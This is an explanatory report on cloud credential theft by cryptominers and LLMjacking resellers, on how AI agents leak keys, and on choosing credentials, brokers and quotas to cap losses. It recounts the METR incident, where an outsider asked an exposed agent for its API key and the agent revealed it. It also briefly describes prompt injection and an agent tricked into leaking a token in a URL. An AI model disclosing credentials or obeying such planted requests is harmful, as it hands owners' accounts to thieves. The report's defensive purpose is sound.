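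An honest miner would shut that server down, but a thief doesn't pay for the servers and so has no reason to shut down inefficient ones or limit how many they run. At Sysdig's ratio, a thief who filled a quota of 1,000 vCPUs in each of 17 regions for three days would make about $890. With a quota of 5 vCPUs per region, they would make about $4.50. A person might ignore the smaller account, but a script that already tries every key it finds would probably use it.

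### The same theft with AI models

Inference theft is also called LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that the thief uses. The Sysdig thief turned to it before trying to rent servers. It begins with the same steps as mining, but the thief then needs customers or their own use for the stolen AI services.

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published on May 6, 2024, described the first known case. The thief had taken cloud credentials from a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a tool for building websites. A script checked whether credentials worked with any of ten AI services, without sending a real question. On AWS, it asked a model for an answer of minus one tokens, which is impossible. A key with access to the model would get an error about the number, while a key without access would be refused, so the thief could tell which keys worked. The thief also seems to have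 used a program that puts many stolen keys behind one address, so customers can use the models without seeing the keys.

Sysdig estimated the possible loss at over $46,000 a day for Anthropic's Claude 2, which AWS's initial quota limited to 500,000 tokens a minute. Input tokens cost $0.008 per thousand and output tokens cost $0.024, so Sysdig used the average, $0.016. At that price, using the full quota costs $8 a minute in one region and $46,080 a day in four. The formula is the same as the one for servers, with tokens per minute in place of vCPUs.

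This figure is a calculation, and Sysdig didn't report an actual bill of that size. The bill could be somewhat higher, although Sysdig calls this the worst case. If a thief asked short questions and got long answers, the account owner would be charged closer to the higher price, at which the limit is $69,120 a day. Even the lower figure is nearly three times what a miner could spend per day with 1,000 vCPUs in each of 17 regions.

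Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day, because thieves had started using Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. Sysdig also counted over 85,000 requests from thieves, 61,000 of them within three hours on July 11, 2024. Some thieves no longer looked for accounts with AI models already switched on, and tried to switch the models on themselves.

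Sysdig could also read some of the prompts. About 95% were role-play, much of it sexual. One came from a student in Russia, where Amazon restricts its services, asking for help with a university project. The sample includes only thieves who hadn't checked whether the account was recording their prompts, so it misses the more careful ones, who may have been selling to businesses.

### The resale market

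By early 2026 there was an organised market for stolen access. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, against AI systems it had set up as bait. It traced part of the activity to silver.inc, a site that sold access to more than 30 AI providers and advertised on Discord and Telegram. According to Techzine, the site charged 40 to 60% less than the official prices. Many of the targets were AI servers left open to the internet without a password, so the thieves didn't need a key to use them. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, calls inference theft the new cryptomining and points out that people with no technical skill can now buy access to a company's AI account and abuse it.

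Unit 42 describes similar sellers, known as transfer stations, many of which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Their customers are often programmers looking for cheap AI, some in places where the provider doesn't offer its service. In some of Unit 42's cases, a transfer station was using exposed credentials within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone discovered and contained the theft.

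In May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike saw a thief with a long-term key get around a refusal. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the thief obtained temporary credentials, gave them more permissions and used the provider's website to complete the steps for access to the models. The thief then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the provider began to limit them. Many looked like paying customers' requests, with different lengths, models and regions. CrowdStrike does not give the final bill.

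The largest reported losses come from cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, published on November 2 in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), Mandiant saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) adds that one reseller left a victim with almost $1 million in costs while charging its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours.

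Sugue gives these last two figures separately, and the million-dollar loss probably built up over days or weeks, not in eight hours. For a loss that large in eight hours, the average call would have had to cost about $2. Unit 42 puts the traffic of a transfer station at tens of millions of calls a day and the fees at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is roughly a cent per call. A million dollars in eight hours would also be a rate of $3 million a day, far above the daily figure that Muncaster quotes.

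Resellers keep much more of the victim's money than miners do. If silver.inc sold $100 worth of stolen AI use at half price, it took in $50 before its own costs, while a miner would have made about $2. This assumes that customers paid for everything the thief used. The $60 subscription is harder to judge because the number of subscribers is unknown. On a bill of $1 million, the reseller would have needed about 315 people paying for one month to match a miner's return. According to Muncaster, Google expects criminals to favor inference theft over mining from now on, which is easy to believe given these numbers.

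A few attackers don't want to earn anything. They run up a victim's AI bill to cause financial damage, which CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting. An estimate based on what thieves can sell would be useless for these attackers, but the upper limit still applies.

### Requests per minute

For AI models, the owner can estimate the largest bill as requests per minute × price per request × minutes until stopped, added up over models and regions. The price per request is hard to estimate because it depends on the length of the question and answer. In Sysdig's log, one 16-token question and its 300-token answer cost about 0.7 cents at Claude 2's prices. A question of about 12,500 tokens, such as one with a long document attached, would have cost 10 cents, not counting the answer. The table applies two round prices to the traffic that investigators observed.

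| Case | Requests per minute | Total at 1 cent each | Total at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, July 2024: 61,000 in three hours | 339 | $610 | $6,100 |
| Mandiant, 2026: 500,000 in under eight hours | over 1,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| CrowdStrike, May 2026: nearly 200,000 in two minutes | nearly 100,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The provider may have rejected some of CrowdStrike's 200,000 requests, which would make the last row too high. If the thief had kept up that speed for an hour, the requests would have cost about $60,000 even at one cent each. The provider's limit on requests therefore capped the bill, as a quota does for servers. Where the provider also limits tokens per minute, as AWS did for Claude 2, that limit is better for the estimate because it covers both short and long requests.

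Unit 42 says that many AI providers don't cap the number of tokens an account can use, because they don't want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict. Instead, they bill for the total at the end of the cycle. The estimate therefore has no upper bound unless the owner sets a spending limit. Unit 42 has also found that a thief who gets into an administrator's account can remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts.

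Restricting the region, the easiest protection against mining, also does less to limit charges for AI models. AWS's new single-region projects can still use AI models on Bedrock in all the default regions, as long as the request doesn't create anything there. Bedrock can also automatically send a request to another region, including one the owner never enabled. An owner who needs to keep the largest possible bill low has to limit which models the key can use and how much. If the agent doesn't call AI models through the cloud account, the key should have no permission to use them.

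Mining with a stolen key and inference theft can both reach an account's limits almost at once. The thieves of November 2025 began mining within ten minutes. According to Muncaster, Google contrasts the sudden charges of inference theft with the "gradual resource consumption" of cryptojacking, but that phrase doesn't describe mining with a stolen key well. The two thefts differ in their limits, which for AI models are often very high or missing.

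### Why inference theft is harder to spot

A miner has to start servers, which the owner or a monitoring tool can find. A thief who uses AI models instead sends requests to a service that the provider already runs, and each request leaves only a line in a log and a charge.

In a company that uses AI, that line looks like all the others. Shivam explains that a single request with a valid credential isn't suspicious, but a pattern can be, such as a sudden increase, an unfamiliar region or a model nobody at the company uses. Resale makes these patterns harder to spot, because hundreds of customers asking different things at different times look a lot like the users of a real product. Activity at 3 a.m. is also weak evidence of theft if the key's rightful holder is an AI agent that calls models day and night.

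CloudTrail records that a request took place and which model it went to, but AWS stores the text only if the owner has turned on a separate log, so the questions are often not recorded. The key-pooling program that Sysdig found skips any AWS key with that log turned on, and later thieves switched the log off. CloudTrail records when someone does this, so an owner can set an alarm for it. When AWS introduced a second way to call its models, thieves were using it within 30 days, and an alarm that watched only for the older command would have missed them.

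The bill also comes late, and in one of Mandiant's cases the thief watched it more closely than the victim did. The thief created an account for a program, used it briefly, deleted it and created another, a method Sugue calls "burn and rotate". Meanwhile, the thief checked the provider's billing page to see how much the victim had been charged so far.

Companies that don't use AI models in the cloud can detect this kind of theft more easily. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never turned on the AI services, so the thief had to do so first. Nobody at such a company has an ordinary reason to turn them on, and Mandiant advises treating an unauthorised activation as a critical incident. It can be the owner's first warning, before the expensive requests begin.

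## Which credential to give an agent, and how agents leak keys

An agent can leak a key the way Mogull and Hellyer did, by publishing a file that still contains it. It can also leak one through records that few programmers had in 2014, such as saved conversations with an AI model. In most of these leaks, somebody copies a secret string that the agent could read. An owner can prevent many of them by choosing a credential that expires quickly or by keeping the secret on a machine the agent can't reach.

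### Commits

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's code, and anyone can read the commits in a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. These secrets include passwords and database logins as well as cloud keys. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks large.

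According to GitGuardian, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. These figures seem to be secrets per hundred commits, because 28.65 million secrets divided by the year's 1.94 billion commits is 1.5%. If so, a single commit with ten keys would count ten times. The 3.2% is also hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures, which peak in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, because a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month.

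The monthly figures are more useful to someone choosing an agent now. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for commits made without the tool. People made 2.16 million commits with Claude Code that month, up from 22 in January. GitGuardian points out that the rate fell around the time Anthropic released a newer model.

Even the higher rate earlier in the year doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. From April its commits had about twice as many lines on average, so the number of secrets per line may have been about the same. People who use a coding agent may also have less experience, or work on projects that need more keys. A person made each of these commits with the tool's help, and GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as simply the tool's failure, because people can ignore its warnings or tell it to do something unsafe.

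GitGuardian has a separate category for commits that an agent makes under its own account, and gives no leak rate for them. So an owner who lets an agent publish code without approval can't assume that December's reassuring figure applies.

### Tool configuration files

Many agents reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server connects the agent to a service such as a database. The server gives the agent's software a list of actions and the inputs each one needs. The AI model picks an action and fills in the inputs, and the server then carries out the action with its own credential and returns the result.

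The server needs the credential, but the model doesn't need to see it. The credential is often stored in the project folder, in a configuration file that tells the agent's software how to start the server. The agent can usually read this file, and anyone who publishes the whole folder publishes the key too.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them. It blames the setup guides for popular MCP servers, many of which tell users to put a key directly in the file. Users can keep the key out of the file by storing it elsewhere and having the file refer to it.

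These files account for less than a thousandth of the secrets GitGuardian found that year. The most common types gave access to search services, databases and office tools such as Notion, and GitGuardian does not list AWS keys among them. The figures are therefore better evidence of a bad habit than of a large supply of keys for miners.

Some agents' files do contain keys that a miner could use. In January 2026 an AI assistant called OpenClaw, formerly Moltbot, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Within days, GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets in folders that OpenClaw users had made public. One gave full control of a financial technology startup's Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run containers. A thief could have run cryptomining containers on the cluster without an AWS key.

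### Prompts and saved transcripts

People also paste keys into conversations with agents. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) examined 230,935 session logs from CAI, a security-testing agent made by Alias Robotics. In 1,059 of them, about one in 218, the user had pasted at least one credential. The logs contained 34 different AWS access keys, from eight usernames.

A typical user pasted a list of keys with a short instruction, such as one to continue from a failed run. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions, probably because an agent sends the conversation so far with each new request to the model, and CAI logs every request in full.

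A pasted key goes to the company that runs the model. The agent's software may also save it in a log, and a monitoring tool may keep another copy. CAI sends its logs to Alias Robotics unless the user turns this off. Alias Robotics shares them with partners and some customers, and the CAI paper treats removing the keys as a job for whoever receives the data. A user who deletes the conversation from their own screen has no control over these copies.

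The rate may be different for other agents. CAI's users are security testers, and some of the keys may have belonged to systems they were testing or attacking. But Mayoral-Vilches counted only what people put in their prompts. An agent can also open a file that contains a key, and the contents go into the transcript without anyone pasting them.

### Malicious packages

Programmers build software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, and a coding agent often installs them. A malicious package can run as soon as the agent installs it and access the same files the agent can.

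GitGuardian analysed the secrets stolen in one such attack, Shai-Hulud 2, which began in November 2025 and used JavaScript packages. The packages searched 6,943 machines and collected 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, so removing it from one file would have left about seven copies. Servers that build and test code automatically made up 59% of the machines. Like many agents, these servers install packages with nobody watching.

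Keeping a key out of files does not always protect it. The criminal group TeamPCP used a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner, to attack LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models and is downloaded 3.4 million times a day. LiteLLM's automated build ran the malicious scanner, which copied a publishing token from the machine's memory (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group then used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. daily.dev's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that these versions looked for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud credentials and keys for AI models.

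### Exposed gateways

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models. The gateway checks who is asking, chooses a model and supplies the right key. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* explains that gateways also log requests and enforce company policies. With a gateway, the company's agents don't need the model providers' keys, but a thief who breaks into the gateway can get all the keys at once.

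In August 2026 Microsoft described break-ins at three kinds of AI system. One was a LiteLLM gateway open to the internet. The thieves probably combined a flaw that let users run commands with another that weakened the login check. They read the gateway's environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts, where developers often keep keys. The variables included the login for the gateway's database, so the thieves copied the keys stored there as well. They also prepared the server for mining and removed other thieves' miners.

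The thieves also targeted RAGFlow, a program that lets AI models search a company's documents. They changed its start-up code so that it sent them every model key an administrator entered from then on. An administrator who replaced the stolen keys without first cleaning the server would have given the thieves the new ones too.

The third was Kestra, which runs automated tasks. The thieves bypassed its login and created a task that ran their own commands. They then read the environment variables of other containers on the same machine and installed a Monero miner. A key can therefore leak through a program that never used it, just because that program runs on the same server as one that did.

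A more ordinary mining case also involved a gateway. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that on June 12 the security company Darktrace noticed mining on a customer's EC2 server named "LiteLLM-Proxy". The server had downloaded a file that appeared to contain a Monero miner, and it connected to a mining pool within minutes. Its remote login was open to the internet, and Darktrace saw many attempts to connect. But it couldn't prove that the attacker had got in that way, and it found no link to LiteLLM's known flaws.

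The next day, someone with a long-term key for a different user in the same account tried to list and run models on Bedrock, and then to create a new user. The requests came from an IP address in Vietnam, while the existing user's earlier activity had come mostly from Amazon's addresses. The attempts to use the models failed. Darktrace found no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

The mining may have cost the owner very little, since the thief used a server that was already running. The server also had access to Bedrock's models, and earlier cases of inference theft show that using those could have cost far more. There is no report that this thief tried to use them. Sean Malone, of the security company BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE that the pattern has been familiar since at least 2018, and that the gateway matters only because a thief can reach so much from it.

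Attackers are looking for such systems. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes steady attacks on honeypots that imitated LiteLLM and other AI software. The attackers adapted their tools to each product. Some attacked MCP servers that were open to the internet. Others tried prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text that an agent will read, in the hope that the agent follows them.

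### Asking the agent: the METR theft

In March 2026, an outsider obtained a key belonging to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, by asking an agent for it. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal EC2 server and had built a dashboard to control them. The researcher deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, with a Google login to keep strangers out. The key was stored on the server and gave access to publicly available models through METR's account with an AI company.

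METR (2026) calls the dashboard "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written it from the researcher's descriptions. A flaw made the login fail open, so when the check failed, it let everyone in without warning. The dashboard was open to the internet for several days.

METR suspects that the thief found it in a list of newly registered websites. Whenever a website gets a certificate for encrypted connections, its name goes into a public log, and the thief could have searched the log for names that suggested AI agents. The thief then told an agent to reveal its key, and the agent did. METR doesn't name the model or quote the request, so it is unclear whether this took any persuasion. The thief also added their own login key to the server so that they could get back in without going through the agent.

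Over the next three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of AI credits, or nearly $29,000 a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value. METR didn't lose that money, because the AI company had given it the credits for free.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff often run very large tests and were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. Its usage dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had hit those limits. And because METR wasn't paying, no bill alerted anyone, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. An owner who relies on noticing unusual activity has the same problem with any agent whose normal work is heavy and irregular.

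Once staff realised the extra use did not come from a test, they traced it to the researcher's server. METR cut off the researcher's access, stopped the server and kept a copy of its disk, replaced every credential stored on the server, and wiped the researcher's laptop. An outside security firm, Calif, checked the findings. METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials on personal machines and began reviewing the security of any application a researcher wants to make public. It also added spending alerts where it could, cut down on meaningless alarms, and made its credentials expire sooner.

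METR had another security scare in May, when a bug in its public transcript viewer could have let outsiders read unpublished test data, including some from models that were not public. Attackers probing METR's systems interacted with the affected part of the viewer, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

### A long-term key that the agent can read

The simplest choice is to create an access key and give it to the agent in a file or an environment variable. This takes a few minutes and works with nearly every tool. But it blocks none of the routes described so far, because anyone who copies the key can use it from anywhere until someone disables it.

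That can take years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked in 2022 and worked at the time, and more than 64% still worked. It thinks many organisations don't replace them because several systems use the same key, and replacing it could break one of them. Saving a few minutes at the start may therefore create much more work later.

An owner who has to use long-term keys can reduce that work by creating a separate key for each agent. If one leaks, the owner can disable it without stopping the other agents, and the log shows which agent it belonged to. Narrow permissions also help. Hoffman's "storage" key could also start servers, and an attacker used it to start 140 of them.

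### A temporary credential

On AWS, an administrator can create a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time, and decide who may use it. When the agent's software requests the role, AWS gives it a temporary credential. If the agent runs on an EC2 server with a role attached, AWS supplies new credentials automatically, and nobody needs to store a key.

Temporary credentials take more work to set up than a long-term key, especially if the agent runs on a laptop or with another cloud provider, because the software then has to prove its identity in some other way, such as through the company's usual sign-in. Some people keep a long-term key on the laptop and use it to request temporary credentials, but a thief who got into the laptop would take the long-term key. Some services also don't offer temporary credentials.

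A credential that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old commit or a year-old transcript. The exposure window is the time from when strangers can read a key to when the key stops working. A temporary credential keeps that window short even if nobody notices the leak. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) and security agencies from the US and four other countries released joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It recommends using short-lived credentials instead of long-lived secrets, and removing an agent's extra permissions as soon as it finishes the sub-task that required them.

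A credential that expires after an hour still gives thieves enough time to start mining, since those of November 2025 needed only ten minutes. The servers also keep running after the credential expires, so expiry makes a theft less likely but doesn't lower the maximum bill.

The thief can also use the hour to set up longer-lasting access, such as a new user with its own long-term key. The role should therefore not allow the agent to create users or keys, or to change anyone's permissions.

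Temporary credentials are weakest against a thief who stays on the agent's machine, because the thief can get a new one whenever the old one expires. If METR's key had lasted only an hour, the thief could have fetched another through the login they had added to the server. But they would have had to keep coming back, and they would have lost access when METR stopped the server.

### A broker

A broker is a program that holds a credential and makes requests on the agent's behalf. For deployments that need extra security, Anthropic recommends running the broker as a proxy outside the agent's environment. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy adds the credential and passes the request on. The agent receives the response but never sees the credential.

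ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, gives an example of what this prevents. An agent keeps its token for a company wiki in an environment variable. Someone gets the agent to put the token in a web address and open it, and the token ends up in a stranger's server log without any error or alarm. If a proxy adds the token to the agent's requests instead, the agent can still read the wiki but has no token to leak.

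Setting up a broker for common services can take little work. Infisical, which sells software for storing secrets, describes starting its proxy with one command and launching the agent with another. Docker keeps secrets on the user's computer, outside the agent's sandbox. Storing a secret and approving where the broker may use it are separate steps. The approval is important because a broker that added the key to requests for any website would send it to an attacker's site if someone persuaded the agent to visit it.

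AWS needs a more capable broker than the wiki does. Many services accept a token that the broker can add to the request, but AWS requires a signature calculated from the secret and the contents of the request, so the broker has to calculate one for every request. The owner should also check each credential separately. NVIDIA, for example, says that agents in its OpenShell software never receive the keys for AI models. But for services such as GitHub, OpenShell sets environment variables inside the sandbox, which may give the agent access to those credentials.

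A broker stops people from copying the key through the agent, but they can still use it through the agent. If METR had used a broker, its agents would not have had the key, so the thief could not have obtained it from them. The thief could still have given the agents work while the dashboard was open, or sent requests to the broker from the server itself. Ending the theft would have been easier, though, because METR would only have had to stop the server. A broker could also have tracked spending and refused requests above a limit, which METR had no way to set on the key.

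The agent may also be able to obtain a new key through the broker. AWS includes the secret in its response when a program creates an access key. If the broker forwards every request that the credential permits, an agent can request a key and then leak it like any other. The safest broker allows only a short list of actions, such as starting and stopping one small server in one region. Someone has to write that list and update it whenever the agent's job changes, which will probably take more work than installing the proxy.

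The broker is also a target, as the attacks on LiteLLM show. Microsoft advises companies to protect gateways as carefully as their most sensitive secret stores and to keep gateway management pages off the internet. It recommends moving the providers' keys out of environment variables and into a managed secret store. Each team should get a virtual key, which works only at the gateway and has its own spending limit. A virtual key can leak too, but a thief would need access to the gateway to use it and could spend only up to the limit.

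Using an outside company as the broker adds another risk. After a security incident at Composio, which connects agents to other services, Hyperagent told its users in *Composio Security Incident* that neither company could cancel the keys those users had entered. Users had to revoke each key at the service that issued it and create a new one.

| Route | Long-term key | Temporary credential | Broker |
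|---|---|---|---|
| Commits and configuration files | Open until someone disables the key | Open until it expires | Closed, if the key is only in the broker |
| Prompts and transcripts | Open until someone disables the key | Open until it expires | Closed, unless a service's answer contains a key |
| Malicious package on the agent's machine | Package can copy the key | Package can copy each new credential | Package can't copy the key but may be able to send requests |
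| Outsider asks the agent | Agent can reveal the key | Agent can reveal a credential that soon expires | Agent can't reveal the key but can act for the outsider |
| Break-in at the gateway or broker | Thief gets the keys stored there | Thief gets credentials for as long as they have access | Thief gets the keys stored there |

The last row applies only if the company runs a gateway or broker. An owner can limit that damage by giving the broker a temporary credential instead of a long-term key. The broker still keeps the credential away from the agent, and a thief who steals it from the broker can use it only until it expires.

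### How to choose

The joint guidance tells organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly", in a passage that TinyFish quotes, and to put containing the damage ahead of efficiency. Someone setting up an agent can apply that advice in this order:

1. Check whether the agent needs a credential at all. If it only writes instructions that a person will review and run, it doesn't.
2. If it does, create a role that allows only the actions the job requires, and let the agent use temporary credentials that last only slightly longer than the job. Don't let the role create users or keys, or change permissions.
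3. Add a broker if the agent reads text written by strangers, installs packages or takes requests from the internet. Most coding agents do at least one of these. The broker should hold the temporary credential and allow only a short list of actions.
4. If the service offers only long-term keys, keep the key in a broker and set a spending limit there.
5. Give the agent a long-term key it can read only if none of this is possible and the owner could afford the largest bill. Use that key for nothing else, and set a date for replacing it.

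An agent that runs the same test on AWS every night, with no outside input and no new packages, can stop at step 2. METR's agents took requests through a page on the internet and used a key from an AI company. If that company offered only long-term keys, the agents would have needed step 4 and a login that blocked access if it failed.

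## Setting quotas before the key is issued

Even with a short-lived credential, an agent or anyone who steals the credential can start every server that its permissions and the account's quotas allow. Providers now give new accounts low quotas, especially for graphics processors (GPUs), so opening a new account for an agent keeps the possible bill fairly small at first. The possible bill can grow when the provider raises a quota, either on request or automatically.

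### How the defaults came to be low

AWS used to have a limit of 20 instances (virtual machines) per region. Bitnami's guide for its users on AWS, *Understand the default AWS limits*, explains this limit as protection against creating too many resources by accident. In September 2019, AWS (2019) announced that it would count vCPUs instead of instances, with one limit for all the ordinary server families and a separate limit for each of four specialised families, two of which have GPUs.

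The new limits were generous on paper. Cloudsoft, a cloud software company, listed the documented defaults at the time as 1,152 vCPUs for ordinary servers and 128 for each specialised family. AWS now lists 5 and 0. At the $0.0385 per vCPU-hour used earlier for the largest possible bill, a thief who filled the ordinary quota in one region would have cost the owner $44 an hour under the old default, compared with 19 cents an hour under the current one.

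The real drop may have been smaller, because new accounts might have started below the published figures, according to an older AWS FAQ quoted in the forum thread *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*. The current figures come from the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, so owners elsewhere should check the limits in their own console.

| Provider | Ordinary servers | GPU servers |
|---|---|---|
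| AWS | 5 vCPUs per region | 0 |
| Google Cloud | Varies by project | 0 across all regions, as a user reported in 2020 |
| Azure | Check the subscription | 0 for the N series |

Google's GPU quota of zero comes from *Google Cloud* (hamy.xyz, 2020), which describes a quota error that appeared during an attempt to add a GPU to a server for machine learning. The article explains that anyone who sees the same error has probably never changed their GPU quota. The Azure figure comes from *Cloud shadows* (Pranavahebbar, 2025), an article on Microsoft's security blog.

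Providers either give reasons other than stopping miners for these numbers or give no reason. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine quota and limits overview* mentions fairness and reducing spikes in use. Some new Google accounts also have a limit on their total vCPUs across all regions, which Google Cloud says helps to protect its systems and other users. That could include protection from fraud, but Google doesn't mention it. AWS's quota documentation gives no reason for the 5 or the 0.

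Microsoft comes closest to connecting quotas with theft. Pranavahebbar advises customers to treat a quota as a credit limit, but doesn't explain why Azure's GPU quota starts at zero. Scarce hardware is another plausible reason, but it can't be the whole explanation at Google, where the quota was already zero before the rush for AI chips that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Providers may well have had miners in mind too, but their public statements don't establish whether they did.

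### What a quota does to a thief

A quota limits how fast a thief can run up charges, but not the total. If a thief filled AWS's default quota of 5 vCPUs in one region and nobody noticed for a year, the bill would be about $1,700. In all 17 regions that are enabled by default, it would be about $28,700.

Separate quotas for spot instances and containers add to the total capacity a thief can use. Google Cloud also has a separate quota for most machine types, so a thief who has used up the quota for one type can switch to another. Google's all-regions limit works much better against this. In Google's example, a project with 48 vCPUs left in one region but only 32 left in total can start only 32.

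Google's cheap interruptible servers, the equivalent of spot instances, count against the ordinary quota until the owner requests a separate one. After that, the project can't go back to a shared quota. An owner who requests the separate quota to save money therefore also increases the server capacity a thief could use.

Quotas offer little protection against the long-term commitments that an agent might buy to save money. By default, AWS lets an account buy 20 of these commitments, called reserved instances, per region each month, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas*. At the $46,900 calculated earlier for one large server, 20 reserved instances would cost $938,000.

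### How quotas get raised

According to AWS, customers can request a quota increase on a web page, or through a command or program, so an agent with the right permission can request one too. On Google Cloud, the permission to request an increase comes with the Quota Administrator role and with the basic roles, which are broad, ready-made sets of permissions. Someone who gives an agent a basic role to save time may not realise that it lets the agent request quota increases.

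Quotas can also rise without a request. AWS automatically increases them based on use, and its documentation doesn't explain how quickly or by how much. Google says a project's quotas may grow as the customer's usage increases. After months of heavy use, an agent may have a much higher limit than its owner chose, so the owner should check it every month or so.

Attackers sometimes raise quotas too. In July 2023, Microsoft described attackers who took over Azure tenants (organisations' own areas of Microsoft's cloud) to mine cryptocurrency. Some started servers within the existing quota, while others raised the quota first, in some cases up to a month before starting any servers. Microsoft reported charges of more than $300,000 in the attacks it saw, though it isn't clear whether that was one victim's bill.

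These attackers often wanted GPUs. In Microsoft's comparison, an Nvidia A100 mined about seven times as fast as the older, smaller T4, and both were among the three GPU models that attackers abused most. If an Azure account still had its default GPU quota of zero, attackers could not have used it to mine on GPUs until somebody raised the quota.

Microsoft reviews requests for quota increases, and some require a support ticket, so it considers asking for an increase risky for an attacker. At least some attackers still got their increases. Microsoft doesn't say how many requests it refused, so outsiders can't tell how well the review catches thieves. Attackers who weren't allowed to raise the quota used up what was already available, often in several regions.

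More recent attackers have openly asked for large quota increases. In a campaign that Microsoft had followed since June 2025, an attacker used a stolen account to file a support ticket for 960 cores (Azure's term for vCPUs) of one server family in several regions. The attacker also added a guest account to the tenant and used it to ask for more of another family. Pranavahebbar doesn't report whether Microsoft granted either request. The servers that the stolen account created were gone within three hours, while those of the guest account ran for a full day. The attacker wanted the machines for guessing passwords and sending phishing emails, but a miner could file the same kind of ticket.

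A quota doesn't restrict anyone who can raise it, so an agent's credential should never include permission to do so. On Azure, it shouldn't include permission to open support tickets either, since a ticket can also get the quota raised. The owner can then set an alarm for every quota request from the agent's credential. Microsoft's investigators look for quota increases early when they suspect this kind of theft. In most accounts they have to separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, but any request is suspicious if it comes from an agent that isn't supposed to make them. If a thief raises the quota a month before using it, as some did on Azure, the alarm also gives the owner plenty of time to respond.

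### Setting an agent's limits

A quota applies to a whole account or project, not to a single key. If an agent shares an account with a busy website, the quota has to be high enough for the website, and a thief with the agent's key can use all of it. The procedure therefore starts with creating a separate account for the agent.

1. Give the agent its own AWS account, Azure subscription or Google Cloud project. Google Cloud confirms that use in one project doesn't affect the quota in another. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to create projects, because each new one could come with its own quota.
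2. Write down the most servers the job will ever run at once, with their type and region, and convert the number to vCPUs.
3. Set the quota slightly above that. AWS recommends adding 10–30% to what the customer uses and plans to use.
4. Set everything else to zero, including other regions, GPU families, spot instances and containers. AWS's instructions cover only increases, so on AWS the practical way to do this is to write the restrictions into the agent's permissions.
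5. Leave out the permission to raise quotas, and have the agent send any request for more to a named person.
6. Start one server too many and check that the provider refuses it.

Suppose an agent tests a web application on four servers in Ireland, each with 2 vCPUs. Its peak is 8 vCPUs, and adding 10–30% gives 8.8 to 10.4. The owner chooses 10, which leaves room for a fifth server. AWS's default of 5 would allow only two servers, so the owner has to request an increase, but only for Ireland.

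If a thief filled that quota for 72 hours, the bill would be about $28. But the other 16 regions still have their default quota of 5 vCPUs each, and filling those 80 vCPUs would add about $222. Almost 90% of the possible bill for ordinary servers would come from regions the agent doesn't use. A condition that limits the agent's credential to Ireland stops anyone who steals it from running up that part of the bill.

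The $28 could still be too low, because AWS's ordinary quota also covers servers with extra memory or fast disks, which cost more per vCPU. The owner can prevent this by allowing only the type of server the tests need. On Google Cloud, if the project has an all-regions limit, the owner could set it to 10 vCPUs instead of dealing with each region separately.

### What low quotas cost

A low quota also stops work that the owner wants. If the agent in Ireland had to simulate heavy traffic from 40 servers, AWS would refuse to start most of them, and the test would wait until somebody approved an increase. Approval can take a while or never come. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a Google Cloud customer describes trying to get a single GPU to train a Korean speech model, at an estimated $35 to $140 a month. The request form accepted only values "between 0 and 0", and Google's system automatically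 rejected the request when the customer made it by command.

Another customer, miend, wrote in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0* that they had paid Google for years and still got automatic refusals. The sales team said it couldn't help because the project was personal. Two forum complaints can't show how often this happens, but an owner who needs GPUs should request quota well before the agent needs them.

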